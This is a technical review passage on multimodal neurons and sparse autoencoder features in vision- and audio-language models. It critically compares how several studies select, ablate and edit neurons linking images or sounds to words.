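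If the projector translated image patches into words, its vector for a horse patch should be close to GPT-J's vector for "horse" or a related word. The team took 1,000 COCO images, found the five tokens closest to each projected vector, and scored those tokens against the image. They did the same with random vectors. The tokens from real images had an average CLIPScore of 19.17, compared with 19.22 for those from random vectors. The BERTScores were also close, at 0.3291 and 0.3286. For a photograph of a snowboarder, the tokens closest to one patch were "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets".

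The team concludes that the translation happens inside GPT-J. The result supports this, but the projected vectors must still carry information about the image, because GPT-J captions the images competently and has no other source of information about them. The vectors must encode this information in directions that GPT-J can use but that don't coincide with the vectors of the matching words.

More recent work on other models fits this account. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) uses a method called MC-Lens to read the names of concepts from a vision-language model's intermediate states, for both images and text. It reports that these concepts can influence later computation. So a concept may have no readable name at the projector's output and acquire one in later layers. However, MC-Lens reads whole states and does not identify the neurons responsible.

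### The neurons behind the first noun

For each caption's first noun, Schwettmann and colleagues picked the 100 neurons with the highest gradient scores, about 0.02% of the neurons in GPT-J. The words linked to the interpretable half of these neurons fitted the images somewhat better than chance, based on the CLIPScore and BERTScore figures given earlier. The team averaged each image's maximum score, so those figures seem to describe the best-fitting neurons rather than typical ones.

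The supplement lists the 20 highest scores for each of seven images. These lists show that the words a neuron promotes can be only loosely related to a single object. For one image, the five highest-scoring neurons promote words about animals, birds, aircraft, boats and insects, and the caption's first noun can't have named all of these. Perhaps the neurons respond to something that birds, planes and boats share in photographs, such as a plain background of sky or water. For another image, the list includes neurons for soccer, tennis and rugby.

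Some high-scoring neurons have no recognisable topic. Unit 15864 in layer 9, whose top tokens include "lihood" and "Advertisements", is in the top 20 for five of the seven images. A neuron that contributes to so many captions probably does not represent an object.

Unit 9058 in layer 12 comes much closer to holding the same concept in images and captions. Schwettmann and colleagues report that it is most active on images and regions containing water, across many kinds of scene, and that it promotes "swimming", "swim", "fishes", "water" and "Aqua". Even this neuron promotes "swimming" more strongly than "water", so it is more accurately described as pushing the caption towards the topic of water than towards the word "water".

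The evidence that these neurons respond to the object in the image is stronger. The selected neurons' maps matched object outlines better than random neurons' maps did, but the match varied a lot between images. In eight example images, the averaged maps' intersection over union (IoU) with the object ranged from 0.13 to 0.68.

A neuron could get a high score because it is very active on every image. Schwettmann and colleagues designed their ImageNet test to check this. They found the top 100 neurons for each of 200 training images per class, dropped the uninterpretable ones, and kept the 20 that recurred in the most images of that class. On separate validation images, each set of neurons was most active on its own class. This rules out that the neurons respond equally to everything, but because the team picked diverse classes, it doesn't show whether they would distinguish a horse from a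 zebra.

### Captions without the neurons

The team then ablated increasing numbers of the highest-scoring neurons for each image, starting with 50. Ablating 6,400 of them reduced the probability of the first noun by 80% on average, while ablating random neurons left it largely unchanged.

Eight example captions show what the model wrote instead. "A dog with a cat" became "a lion and a zebra" after 100 ablations and "a tiger and a tiger" after 800, so the captions still described animals, but the wrong ones. Another caption was still about a cake after 1,600 ablations but became "the day" after 6,400. Ablating as many as 6,400 random neurons left seven of the eight captions unchanged.

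The average also hides a problem in these captions, which is that the ablations removed other content but left the person they targeted. The team ranked the neurons by their effect on the caption's first noun, which was "man" in both of the following examples, and ablated those with the highest scores. After 50 ablations, "a man surfing on a wave" became "a man in a kayak on a lake", which keeps the man but loses the surfing and the wave. After 100 ablations, "a man and his horse" became "the soldiers on the road", which still has people but no horse.

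So the ablated neurons affect the caption, but they do not seem specific to the word the team used to select them. This makes sense because a neuron that is active on an image patch changes a vector that attention can draw on for every later word. To show that certain neurons support "horse" in particular, the team would have had to compare how much the probability of "horse" fell with how much the probabilities of other words fell, but the published average covers only the first noun.

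### Neurons at the point of writing

GPT-J with BEiT is an unusual system, not built to compete with mainstream captioning models. The final version of *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) adds a third mainstream model, mPLUG-Owl2, to LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The team had all three models caption 1,000 Flickr photographs, then used the direct contribution score to rank neurons for every noun in each caption, not only the first. LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl2 use an image encoder from CLIP, so part of the link between pictures and words may already exist in the encoder's output.

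Pan and colleagues tested first whether the neurons' top ten tokens resemble the noun. In LLaVA, the top neuron for "church" promotes "church", "churches" and the German words "Kirche" and "Kirchen". The team compared three ways of choosing neurons: by activation alone at the last position, by the gradient score, and by direct contribution. The average BERTScores between the tokens and the noun were:

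| Model | Activation alone | Gradient score | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.236 | 0.652 | 0.794 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.626 | 0.339 | 0.726 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.360 | 0.620 | 0.730 |

Direct contribution scores highest in every model. But in InstructBLIP, the most active neuron for "church" promotes emoticons such as ":-)", and the next two promote unrelated words and fragments. If neurons like these can average 0.626, as the InstructBLIP row shows, a high BERTScore is not good evidence that a list of tokens means the same as the noun.

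A more basic problem is that the direct contribution score already includes how well a neuron's output vector matches the noun, so finding that the two match nearly restates the score's definition.

The same problem affects the test of whether the neurons are specific. Pan and colleagues compared each neuron's score for "related" concepts with its score for random ones. In LLaVA, the average for the most closely related concept was 3.549, against 0.018 for a random concept. But the related concepts are the tokens that the neuron promotes most, so they were bound to score much higher.

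A second check of specificity is more informative. LLaVA described one picture as a hotel lobby with a reception desk, a potted plant and a mural of angels. The team took the top neuron for each of eight nouns in the caption and scored it on all eight. On a scale from 0 to 1, each neuron scored between 0.14 and 1.00 for its own noun and no more than 0.03 for any other. This shows that the model used different neurons to write "desk" and "hotel", but not that different parts of the picture activated them.

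The team also tested whether the same neurons turn up when the image changes (invariance). They shuffled the order of the image patches entering the language model and found that more of the top neurons stayed the same when ranked by direct contribution than by the gradient score. However, they counted only nouns that appeared in the caption both before and after the shuffle. A neuron that pushes the model toward "dog" will probably contribute whenever the model writes "dog", even if the neuron has no connection to the image.

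The overlap across five photographs of the same thing needs similar caution. With direct contribution, the share of common neurons was mostly over 40% in both mPLUG-Owl2 and InstructBLIP. With the gradient score, Pan and colleagues found much lower shares, mainly under 10% in LLaVA, under 30% in InstructBLIP and under 20% in mPLUG-Owl2. They treat the higher figures as a strength of their method. But five photographs of dogs show different dogs in different places, while the word "dog" is the same each time, so we should expect less overlap from a score that measures the effect of the image patches, even if it works well.

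The activation maps are better evidence because the image patches played no part in choosing the neurons. Pan and colleagues chose the neurons using only the last position before the word, then looked at their activations on the patches. In a photograph that LLaVA captioned "a man wearing a yellow hat and smiling", the neurons for "hat" were most active around the hat. However, the team presents these maps as examples and does not measure how often they match the object.

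### Swapping one word for another

Pan and colleagues also used the neurons to edit captions. To turn "bird" into "cat", they take the top neurons for "bird" (usually five) and adjust each output vector by an amount $\Delta v_k$, giving $v_k' = v_k + \Delta v_k$, so as to lower

$$\text{loss} = a_k\,(v_k' \cdot u_{\text{bird}} - v_k' \cdot u_{\text{cat}}) + \beta\,\lVert \Delta v_k \rVert_2$$

The first part decreases as the neuron promotes "cat" more and "bird" less. The second part, with weight $\beta$, keeps the change small so that the rest of the caption stays intact. The adjustment doesn't require further training of the whole model.

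After the edit, LLaVA described a bird on a beach as "a cat walking on the beach near the water". In two new photographs, the edited model described a bird in a puddle as a cat in a puddle, and it described a river without birds exactly as it had before the edit. The team also replaced "cat" in "a white cat sleeping in a tree" with "monkey", "clock", "iPhone" and "food" in all three models. InstructBLIP produced "a white clock sleeping in a tree", while LLaVA wrote "a white clock sitting on a tree stump". LLaVA probably changed the verb because each word it writes becomes input for the next.

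These results show that a handful of neurons can control a word, which is useful for correcting captions. They are weaker evidence of what the neurons represented before the edit, because lowering the first part of the loss adds the "cat" direction to the output vector and subtracts the "bird" direction. That would push any neuron towards "cat" if it was active when the model was about to write "bird". The two new photographs show that the edited neurons matter for another bird and not for a river. But the model was about to write "bird" only for the bird photograph, so we can't tell whether the neurons depend on the bird in the picture or only on the upcoming word.

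### Removing the object from the image

To separate the effect of the picture from that of the word, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, show a model the same image with and without an object and find the neurons whose activations differ most.

They generate the images with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from text, using sentences that mention the object. The program's attention values indicate which parts of the picture correspond to the word, such as "dog". The team replaces those patches with random noise at an early stage of the vision encoder and leaves the others alone. The model then captions both versions. In one example, LLaVA-NeXT wrote "a dog swimming in the water" for the original and "water with ripples" for the altered image. For each neuron, the team calculates

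$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_k(j) \;-\; \frac{1}{T'}\sum_{j=1}^{T'} a_k'(j)$$

where $a_k(j)$ is the neuron's activation at the $j$-th token of the original caption, which has $T$ tokens, and the primes mark the caption of the altered image. The team takes the 100 neurons with the largest differences for each image. It then ranks them by how consistently they appear across images of the same object and how large their differences are, and keeps the top fifth. Across 80 kinds of object, this left an average of 601 neurons per object in LLaVA-NeXT and 847 in Janus-Pro, or 0.17% and 0.26% of the neurons under study.

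This approach avoids two weaknesses of the earlier scores. Those scores measure the effect on a single token, so when a name has several tokens, they use only the first. In one LLaVA caption that Pan and colleagues analysed, the top neuron for "toy" promotes "to", "To" and "TO". In an InstructBLIP caption, the top neuron for "knife" promotes "kn" and "Knight". Wang and colleagues average over the whole caption, so they can look for neurons related to "fire hydrant" as easily as for "dog". Their selection also doesn't use the vocabulary, so they can still find a neuron that responds to the dog if the model writes "puppy" instead of "dog".

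The neurons selected by the new method tend to promote words on the right topic. For "kite" in LLaVA-NeXT, its top neuron promotes "flight", "flying" and "fly", whereas the top neuron by direct contribution score promotes "k" and "children". But the overall improvement is small. In LLaVA-NeXT, the average BERTScore between the neurons' tokens and the object's name was 0.560 for the new method, 0.549 for direct contribution and 0.533 for the gradient score. In Janus-Pro, the scores were 0.534, 0.530 and 0.527. For names with several tokens, the new method scored only 0.411 in LLaVA-NeXT and 0.393 in Janus-Pro.

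Neurons that Wang and colleagues select by activation score about as well as those selected by direct contribution, even though only the direct contribution method guarantees that a neuron's output matches the word. Selecting neurons by their output therefore probably isn't the whole reason for the agreement. However, the comparison has no random neurons, and unrelated tokens can have high BERTScores, so we don't know how far 0.560 is above chance. The team also limited the comparison to neurons with interpretable words.

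The new method's maps matched object outlines better than the older methods' maps for the eight objects the team compared. In one photograph of a chair, the new method's IoU was 0.52, compared with 0.31 for direct contribution and 0.34 for the gradient score. Part of this advantage may come from how the team combined the maps. For the new method, it gave more weight to the neurons most strongly associated with the object, but for the older methods it took a plain average.

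A serious complication is that the two captions contain different words, and the model takes the words it has already written as input. A neuron might be active after "a dog" because "dog" is now in the text, and inactive during "water with ripples" because that word is absent. The method would then select a neuron that responds to the word rather than to the animal in the picture. To avoid this, one could simply feed the model the same caption in both cases and compare activations at each position, so that only the image differed.

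Wang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers to questions about images. When they zeroed the neurons for the objects and for question words such as "what" and "how many", accuracy fell by around 10%, while suppressing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. Amplifying the object neurons helped very little, raising LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on one set of questions from 64.51% to 64.59%. The neurons therefore seem necessary for some answers, but these tests do not measure whether the neurons make the model more likely to name the object in a caption.

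### Why the methods find different layers

The gradient score picks out neurons mostly in early layers, while direct contribution picks out neurons mostly in late layers, including in mPLUG-Owl2. Much of this difference comes from the positions at which the two methods score neurons, rather than from where the model connects images to words.

The gradient score applies to neurons at image patches, which can affect the caption only through attention in a later layer. No layer follows the last one, so its neurons have a gradient score of exactly zero at image patches, and neurons in the layers just before it have few chances to contribute. The method is therefore biased towards earlier layers.

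Direct contribution has the opposite bias. At the last position before the new word, a late neuron can change the word's logit directly. An early neuron there may matter just as much, but the score leaves out any effect it has through later layers.

Both findings could be true of the same model. Early neurons might add detail to the patches that show a horse, attention might move that information to the last position, and late neurons might then promote "horse". Wang and colleagues applied both scores to the same models, and their results support this explanation. For "kite" in LLaVA-NeXT, the top neuron was in layer 4 by the gradient score and in layer 31 by direct contribution. In Janus-Pro, the layers were 6 and 29. Their own method, which records activations while the model is writing, also finds most of its neurons in the higher layers.

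The model's design also seems to matter. Fu and colleagues used direct contribution to study how models recall facts about a person or thing. They found that when an image identified the subject, the neurons most involved were in shallower layers in InstructBLIP and deeper layers in LLaVA. They suggest that the component InstructBLIP uses to compress the image causes the difference. This seems to conflict with the finding that InstructBLIP's captioning neurons are mostly in the higher layers, but recalling a fact and naming a visible object may well involve different neurons.

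### How much of the agreement does the selection guarantee?

Suppose two neurons are active just before a model writes "horse". One has an activation of 4, and the match between its output vector and "horse" is 0.5, so its direct contribution is 2. The other has an activation of 20 but a match of only 0.02, so its contribution is 0.4. The ranking puts the first neuron on top, even if the second responds far more strongly to horses in images. The words that the top neurons promote will include "horse", but they would include it even in a text-only model finishing the sentence "The cowboy climbed onto his". The match between the neurons' words and the caption therefore can't be evidence that the neurons respond to horses in images.

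This objection applies most strongly to Pan and colleagues. The resemblance between tokens and nouns, the comparison with random concepts and much of the stability across images follow from how they chose the neurons. The successful edits show that the neurons control the word, but the score already selects for neurons that do this.

The gradient score of Schwettmann and colleagues is less open to this objection, because it includes a neuron's indirect effects through later layers. A neuron can score highly for a noun even if its own output vector doesn't match that noun, and the lists with aircraft, boats and word fragments show that this happens often. When the words do fit the image, that is a real finding, though a modest one because the differences in CLIPScore and BERTScore are small. The ablation result is less surprising, because the gradient score already estimates how much the word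 depends on each neuron, and a fall in the word's probability mainly confirms that the estimate works.

Activation maps provide a more independent test, but how independent depends on how the neurons were selected. The gradient score selects neurons for their values at particular patches, and for one image in the supplement, 19 of the 20 highest scores came from a single patch. If that patch lies on the object, those neurons' maps will overlap the object at least partly because of the selection. Pan and colleagues avoid this problem by selecting neurons at the last position, but they give no statistics for their maps.

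The ImageNet experiment by Schwettmann and colleagues is the best evidence against the objection. The team selected neurons on one set of images and measured their activations on another, so nothing in the selection guaranteed that the neurons would prefer new images of the same class. That preference, together with the neurons' effect on the captions, shows that GPT-J contains neurons that respond to a kind of object and help determine how the model describes it. The results Wang and colleagues got with altered images suggest the same about newer models, unless the difference in wording between the two captions explains them.

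Even this evidence doesn't show how often neurons that respond to an object also promote its name. A model could have 1,000 neurons that respond selectively to horses, of which only 50 promote the word "horse". A search that starts from the word would find those 50, and a test on new photographs would confirm that all of them respond to horses. The agreement would look perfect, even though 95% of the horse neurons don't promote the word. If the researchers looked only at the 50 neurons with the highest scores, the same search could give the same result in a model where all 1,000 promote "horse".

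## Do the same neurons respond when the concept is read as text?

Some neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to words for it. Estimates of how many neurons respond to both images and text range from under 4% to about 45%, mainly because researchers set very different standards for what counts as a response. The highest estimates count neurons that are active on both images and text, even if the images and text are unrelated.

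Researchers can record these responses for every neuron in a model, so they can also find neurons that respond to an object without promoting its name. Most of the captioning experiments miss these neurons. However, when researchers record these responses, the model is reading the text rather than writing it.

### Sorting neurons by what activates them

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* sorts all 352,256 feed-forward neurons in a version of LLaVA 1.5. The team ran the model on about 23,000 photographs with detailed descriptions. For each neuron, they kept the 50 photograph-description pairs that activated it most, set negative activations to 0, and rescaled the rest so that the neuron's maximum was 10.

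A neuron counts as responding to the photograph in a pair if its activation exceeds 2 on more than four patches. It counts as responding to the description if its activation exceeds 3 on more than two tokens. Each pair is therefore visual, text, multimodal (both) or unknown (neither), and the proportions of the four types among the 50 pairs describe the neuron:

$$p_v + p_t + p_m + p_u = 1$$

For example, a neuron that responds only to the photograph in 30 pairs, to both parts in 15 and to neither in 5 has $p_v = 0.6$, $p_m = 0.3$ and $p_u = 0.1$. The team repeated the analysis on InternVL 2.5, another vision-language model. These are the shares of neurons with more than 80% of their pairs in one type:

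| Type | LLaVA 1.5 | InternVL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Unknown | 5.7% | 12.8% |

Clear multimodal neurons are rare, but so are clear neurons of any type. About 69% of the neurons in each model don't reach 80% for any of the four types. Many of these presumably respond to both photographs and descriptions some of the time.

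In both models, the clearest visual and text neurons are mostly in the early and middle layers, while the clearest multimodal neurons are more common in the later ones. The team suggests that the models first process images and text separately and then combine them. However, the models always received each photograph together with its description. By the later layers, attention could have carried information from the doughnuts in the photograph to the position of the word "doughnuts", so a neuron active at that word may be reacting partly to the picture. To rule this out, the team would have needed to run the descriptions without the photographs.

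The sorting rule also does not depend on what the patches and words are about. A neuron that activated on patches of sky and on the first word of every sentence would count as multimodal. The team judged by inspection whether the concepts match, and some of its examples are open to interpretation. One neuron responds to both doughnuts and carrots. Another activates on words such as "walking" and "standing" and on the parts of a photograph that show zebras. The team takes the shared concept to be what the zebras are doing, but the same image regions would fit "zebra" or "animal" just as well.

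The unknown neurons affect LLaVA's answers, though less than the average neuron does. When the team removed the 14.6% of neurons with $p_u$ of at least 0.6, accuracy on questions about images fell from 65.6% to 58.9%. Removing the same number of random neurons reduced it to 54.3%. The team suggests that the unknown neurons may be redundant because they respond weakly to everything, but the drop in accuracy is a reason not to judge neurons by their responses alone.

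### Predicting activations from a description

The same team tried to automate the step from "active on both" to "active on the same concept". It gave GPT-4o five of a neuron's top pairs, with the activation written next to each token and the photograph shaded so that only the active patches were clearly visible. GPT-4o then described in one sentence what the neuron responds to. For one neuron, shading the photographs changed the description from "things related to indoor settings or rooms" to "things related to lamps".

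To check a description, the team used it to predict the neuron's activations on other pairs. A program called Grounded SAM 2 outlined whatever fitted the description in the photograph, and the team assigned 1 to the patches inside the outline and 0 to the rest. GPT-4o predicted a value from 0 to 10 for each token of the text. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, averaged over the two parts for a multimodal neuron:

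$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_{\text{image}} + r_{\text{text}})$$

This could be a good test of a shared concept, because one sentence has to predict the neuron's activations on both the picture and the words. The predictions were poor across 800 clear neurons of each type in LLaVA, with an average correlation of 0.160 for visual neurons, 0.240 for text neurons and 0.235 for multimodal neurons. The scores for InternVL were lower. Even a correlation of 0.240 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in activations. When GPT-4o wrote its descriptions from five random pairs instead of the pairs that activated each neuron most, multimodal neurons still scored 0.175, so much of the score does not depend on seeing those top pairs.

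The low scores don't prove that the neurons lack a shared concept, because a poor description or inaccurate simulators could also cause them. Grounded SAM 2, for instance, can only predict that a patch is fully active or not active at all. A high score wouldn't have proved much either, because a description such as "doughnuts and numbers" could predict a neuron that responds to doughnuts in pictures and to numbers in text. A stricter test would be to write the description from the photographs alone and use it to predict the activations on text.

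### Active on both, but for unrelated reasons

The highest estimate comes from research with a practical aim. Training a language model to handle images often damages its language skills, and Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NeuPAT*, looked for neurons to protect during this training. They scored each neuron $k$ on 2,048 samples with images and, separately, on 2,048 text prompts:

$$s_k = \lVert v_k \rVert \cdot \text{RMS}(a_k)$$

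Here $\lVert v_k \rVert$ is the length of the neuron's output vector, and RMS is the root mean square of its activation over all tokens. The score therefore measures how large a neuron's output usually is, but not what activates the neuron or which words it promotes. In each layer, the team took the smallest set of neurons that made up 80% of the total score for the image samples, and did the same for the text prompts. About 45% of neurons were in both sets, around 20% only in the text set, around 20% only in the image set, and roughly 15% in neither.

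The 45% sounds like a lot of common ground between images and text, but it is close to what chance would give. Each set contains about 65% of the neurons, and two random sets of that size would share

$$0.65 \times 0.65 \approx 0.42$$

or 42% of all neurons. The cut-off of 80% also affects the result, since a higher one makes both sets larger and leaves more neurons in common.

The samples could not have shown whether a neuron responds to the same concept in images and text. The text prompts include programming tasks and maths problems, while the image samples come from an unrelated collection of pictures with questions and answers. Nobody labelled the concepts in either. A neuron that responded to horses in the pictures and brackets in the code would still count as "shared". Because the image samples also contain text, a neuron could count as shared without responding to any image patch.

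The categories are still useful for training. Jin and colleagues froze the text neurons, limited how much the shared ones could change and trained the others freely. The model averaged 49.1 on 11 language tests, compared with 43.9 after ordinary training, and performed about the same on images. Assigning neurons to the categories at random worked less well, so the categories capture something about how the model uses its neurons. But the team describes them as approximations based on responses, not causal explanations.

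In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an even larger overlap between two separate models solving maths problems. Qwen2.5-Math received only text, while Qwen2.5-VL also received images. Of the 6,312 neurons that were important in at least one model, 4,703 (74.5%) were important in both. The team uses "neuron" more broadly than usual, to include rows and columns of the attention weights, and most of the shared units are in attention. When the team switched off the shared units in three vision-language models, their accuracy on a visual maths test dropped to zero. A model that had lost only a mathematical concept would probably still get some answers right, so these units may be needed to produce any sensible answer, and a large overlap can consist mostly of such general-purpose units.

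### One fact, asked about in three ways

To keep the subject the same, Fu and colleagues asked for the same fact in three ways. For example, they asked "What is Cher's birth name?" without a picture, then showed a picture of her and asked for the original name of "the person in the photo." In the third version, they gave the model both the picture and her name.

In InstructBLIP, the neurons that contributed most to the answer hardly overlapped between the text question and the picture question. This result is more puzzling given the third version of the question, which included both the name and the picture. Its top neurons had an overlap of about 0.93 with those for the picture question and almost none with those for the text question. The text question and the combined question both included the name, but it seems to have made little difference to which neurons contributed most.

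Fu and colleagues conclude that the model stores knowledge in separate pathways for text and images, and that a picture makes it use the image pathway. But any picture might change which neurons are active, whether or not it shows Cher. Adding an unrelated picture to the text question would test this. If the top neurons changed just as much, the low overlap would be due to the presence of an image rather than a separate store of knowledge about Cher.

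The model may also fail to recall the fact from the picture. When InstructBLIP was asked which country the Angora rabbit comes from, its top neuron for the text question promoted country names ("England", "Australia" and "Germany"), but its top neuron for the picture question promoted "hole" and "golf". Fu and colleagues acknowledge that when a model doesn't recognise the subject of a picture, the method can pick out neurons that have little to do with that subject. Some of the low overlap could therefore come from comparing a successful recall with a failed one.

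The team's editing experiments show how far the separation matters in practice. To replace a fact with a false one, such as a new birth name for Cher, they took the top neurons for one kind of question (20 in InstructBLIP and 40 in LLaVA) and adjusted their output vectors until the model gave the new answer. Their full method edits the text neurons and the image neurons in turn. The results after only the first of these edits show how well a change made through one kind of question carries over to the other. The table gives the percentage of questions that the model answered with the new fact:

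| Model | Neurons edited | Text-only questions | Questions with a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Text | 88.7% | 60.7% |
| InstructBLIP | Image | 86.7% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA | Text | 65.9% | 25.8% |
| LLaVA | Image | 63.9% | 88.5% |

In LLaVA, each edit worked much better on the kind of question the team used to make it. But every edit also had some effect on the other kind, and in InstructBLIP the image edit worked slightly better on text-only questions than on questions with a picture. This is surprising because the two groups of neurons barely overlap in that model.

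One explanation is that a neuron outside the top 20 for the text question can still be active during it. If it is moderately active, its edited output vector will push the model towards the new answer. So a small overlap between top neurons does not mean that the remaining neurons work separately. The InstructBLIP result needs some caution, though, because the scores after the image edit alone are almost identical to those after a text edit followed by an image edit. The image edit may determine the outcome either way, or the published figures may contain a mistake.

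### Matching sounds with sentences

The most carefully controlled of these comparisons concerns sound. Lin and colleagues studied three audio-language models, Qwen2.5-Omni, DeSTA2.5-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, with 24 labels: nine animals, five emotions, two genders and eight spoken languages. They presented the recordings and the descriptive sentences in separate runs, which the experiment with photographs and descriptions did not do. A neuron's response to "The speaker feels angry" therefore could not come from a recording of an angry voice.

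As reported above, matching labels shared more neurons than mismatched ones, whereas the cosine similarity of whole activation vectors barely separated them. To put a number on this difference, Lin and colleagues made a grid for each model and type of label, with a row for every audio label, a column for every text label, and the similarity of the pair in each cell. They then calculated how much of the variation in the grid depends on whether the labels match:

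$$\text{share} = \frac{(n-1)\,d^2}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, $d$ is the difference between the means of the matching and mismatched cells, and $SS_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of all the cells' squared deviations from their overall mean. For cosine similarity, the share was below 2% for emotions, genders and languages in every model, and at most 9.7% for animals. For the overlap of top neurons, it ranged from 9% to 92%.

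Cosine similarity performs badly here because it includes every neuron, and most of them have little to do with the label. Two vectors can therefore be similar without sharing a concept, and a concept they do share may have almost no effect on their similarity. For the same reason, a low similarity between the vectors for a horse photograph and the word "horse" would not rule out shared neurons.

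In the steering experiment, the team calculated the shifts from sentences alone and applied them while the model processed recordings. If the neurons mean the same thing in audio as in text, a shift towards "happy" should make the model more likely to give that answer for a sad voice. This table breaks down the 42 successes out of 72 reported earlier, by showing for how many labels the shared neurons did significantly better than random ones:

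| Model | Animals | Emotions | Genders | Languages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 4 of 9 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 7 of 8 | 18 of 24 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 8 | 7 of 24 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 6 of 8 | 17 of 24 |

DeSTA2.5-Audio receives a transcript along with the audio, which may explain its weak result for languages, because the transcript reveals the language in at least 83% of those recordings. But the transcript can't explain the result for animals, because it was empty for 94% of the animal recordings. DeSTA2.5-Audio is also the only one of the three whose language model stayed frozen while the system learned to handle audio. Some of the agreement may develop when the language model trains on both kinds of input, but three models are too few to tell.

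Ablation usually caused selective damage, as it did for emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, ablating the shared neurons for a task harmed that task before it harmed the others. The two exceptions were again in DeSTA2.5-Audio, for animals and languages.

The earlier check with synonyms, such as "furious" for "angry", also suggests that the neurons respond to the emotion rather than to a particular word. Ablating the largest tested set of neurons selected with synonyms reduced Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on emotions by 16.1%, compared with 18.6% for the same number of original neurons and less than 4% for random ones.

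These results are good evidence that audio-language models reuse some of their text neurons to recognise sounds. It is uncertain how well the results apply to pictures. Emotion, gender and language are qualities of a whole recording, whereas a horse occupies a few patches of a photograph that may also contain other objects. The animal sounds are the closest equivalent to objects in pictures, but steering worked for only 12 of those 27 combinations. The design would be easy to adapt by using photographs of horses in one run and sentences about horses in another.

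### From reading a word to writing it

The audio models answered with a letter from a multiple-choice list, so steering the shared neurons for "happy" could succeed without making the word "happy" more likely. The neurons might change how later layers represent the voice, and other neurons might then select the letter.

In *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, Sato and Takagi (2025) linked a neuron's response to a picture with a word the model writes. They used 90 photographs and MiniGPT-4, which joins a vision encoder to the language model Llama 2. A program removed one object, such as a bear, from each photograph and filled in the background. Sato and Takagi first selected neurons whose activations on the image patches were much higher with the bear than without it. Of these, they kept only the neurons with a high gradient score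 for the word "bear" in the caption.

Measuring activations on the image patches avoids a problem with the earlier experiment that compared whole captions of images with and without an object. The patches come before the caption, so the caption's wording cannot affect their activations.

The team then added random noise to the selected neurons' activations on the image patches. In one case, MiniGPT-4 no longer mentioned the bear and instead described "a large, dark-haired man standing on a rocky outcropping". When the team disturbed neurons chosen by gradient score alone, the model produced a string of Rs. Sato and Takagi report that disturbing their neurons removed the target object from captions more effectively than disturbing neurons chosen by gradient score or direct contribution. The comparison with direct contribution is unfair because most of the neurons chosen by that score were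 in the final layer, where noise on the image patches cannot reach the caption.

The second filter uses the caption word, so it partly guarantees that the remaining neurons affect that word. The neurons it rejects may be more informative, because they respond to the bear in the photograph but contribute little to the word "bear". Counting them would help to estimate how often this mismatch occurs, though the count would depend on where the team set its two thresholds.

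None of these comparisons between reading text and seeing or hearing something tests whether the shared neurons also promote the word one step earlier, when the model is about to write it. A neuron's response to the written word doesn't show this, because a neuron that activates after "horse" is in the text acts too late to help write it.

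## Do sparse autoencoder features agree across image and text better than neurons do?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) extract features that respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons do, at least in images. It is less certain whether these features also agree better between images and text, because the result depends heavily on how researchers train the SAE. Ordinary training can split one concept into an image feature and a text feature, even in artificial data designed so that both modalities share the concept. In models that write text, many features respond to both images and words, but the images that activate a feature often have a different description from the words that activate it. In the experiment closest to captioning, changing one image feature often, but far from always, changed what the model wrote.

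### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on a finished model's internal vectors. It learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For a vector $x$, such as the residual stream at one position, the version that Lanza and colleagues use computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(x - b))\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} z + b$$

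The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature in the dictionary a score. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps only the $K$ largest as the features' activations. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation, then sums the results and a fixed vector $b$ to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts $W_{\text{enc}}$, the feature directions and $b$ to bring $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. In the SAE that Lanza and colleagues studied, the dictionary has 131,072 features and $K$ is 256, so the SAE reconstructs each position from fewer than 0.2% of its features.

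Like a neuron, an SAE feature has a detector (in the encoder) and a fixed direction that it writes (in the decoder), so we can study its image response, text response and output effect. Unlike a neuron, it is part of a description of the model rather than the model itself. To test a feature's output effect, researchers usually run the model with an edited reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in place of the original activation $x$, which also removes anything the SAE failed to reconstruct.

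SAEs might help with cases like the neuron that activates on both horses and striped awnings but always promotes the word "horse". If the model stores "horse" and "striped awning" as separate directions that overlap on this neuron, an SAE may be able to recover them as separate features. The horse feature would then be inactive on a shopfront with an awning, and the mismatch between picture and word would disappear.

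However, the training objective only rewards accurate reconstruction with few features. It has no term for concepts or for whether a vector came from a photograph or a sentence. If two horse features, one for images and one for text, reconstruct the vectors better than a single feature would, training will favour two.

### Are SAE features purer than neurons?

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether SAE features respond to a narrower range of images than neurons do. For each neuron or feature, they calculated a monosemanticity score:

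$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

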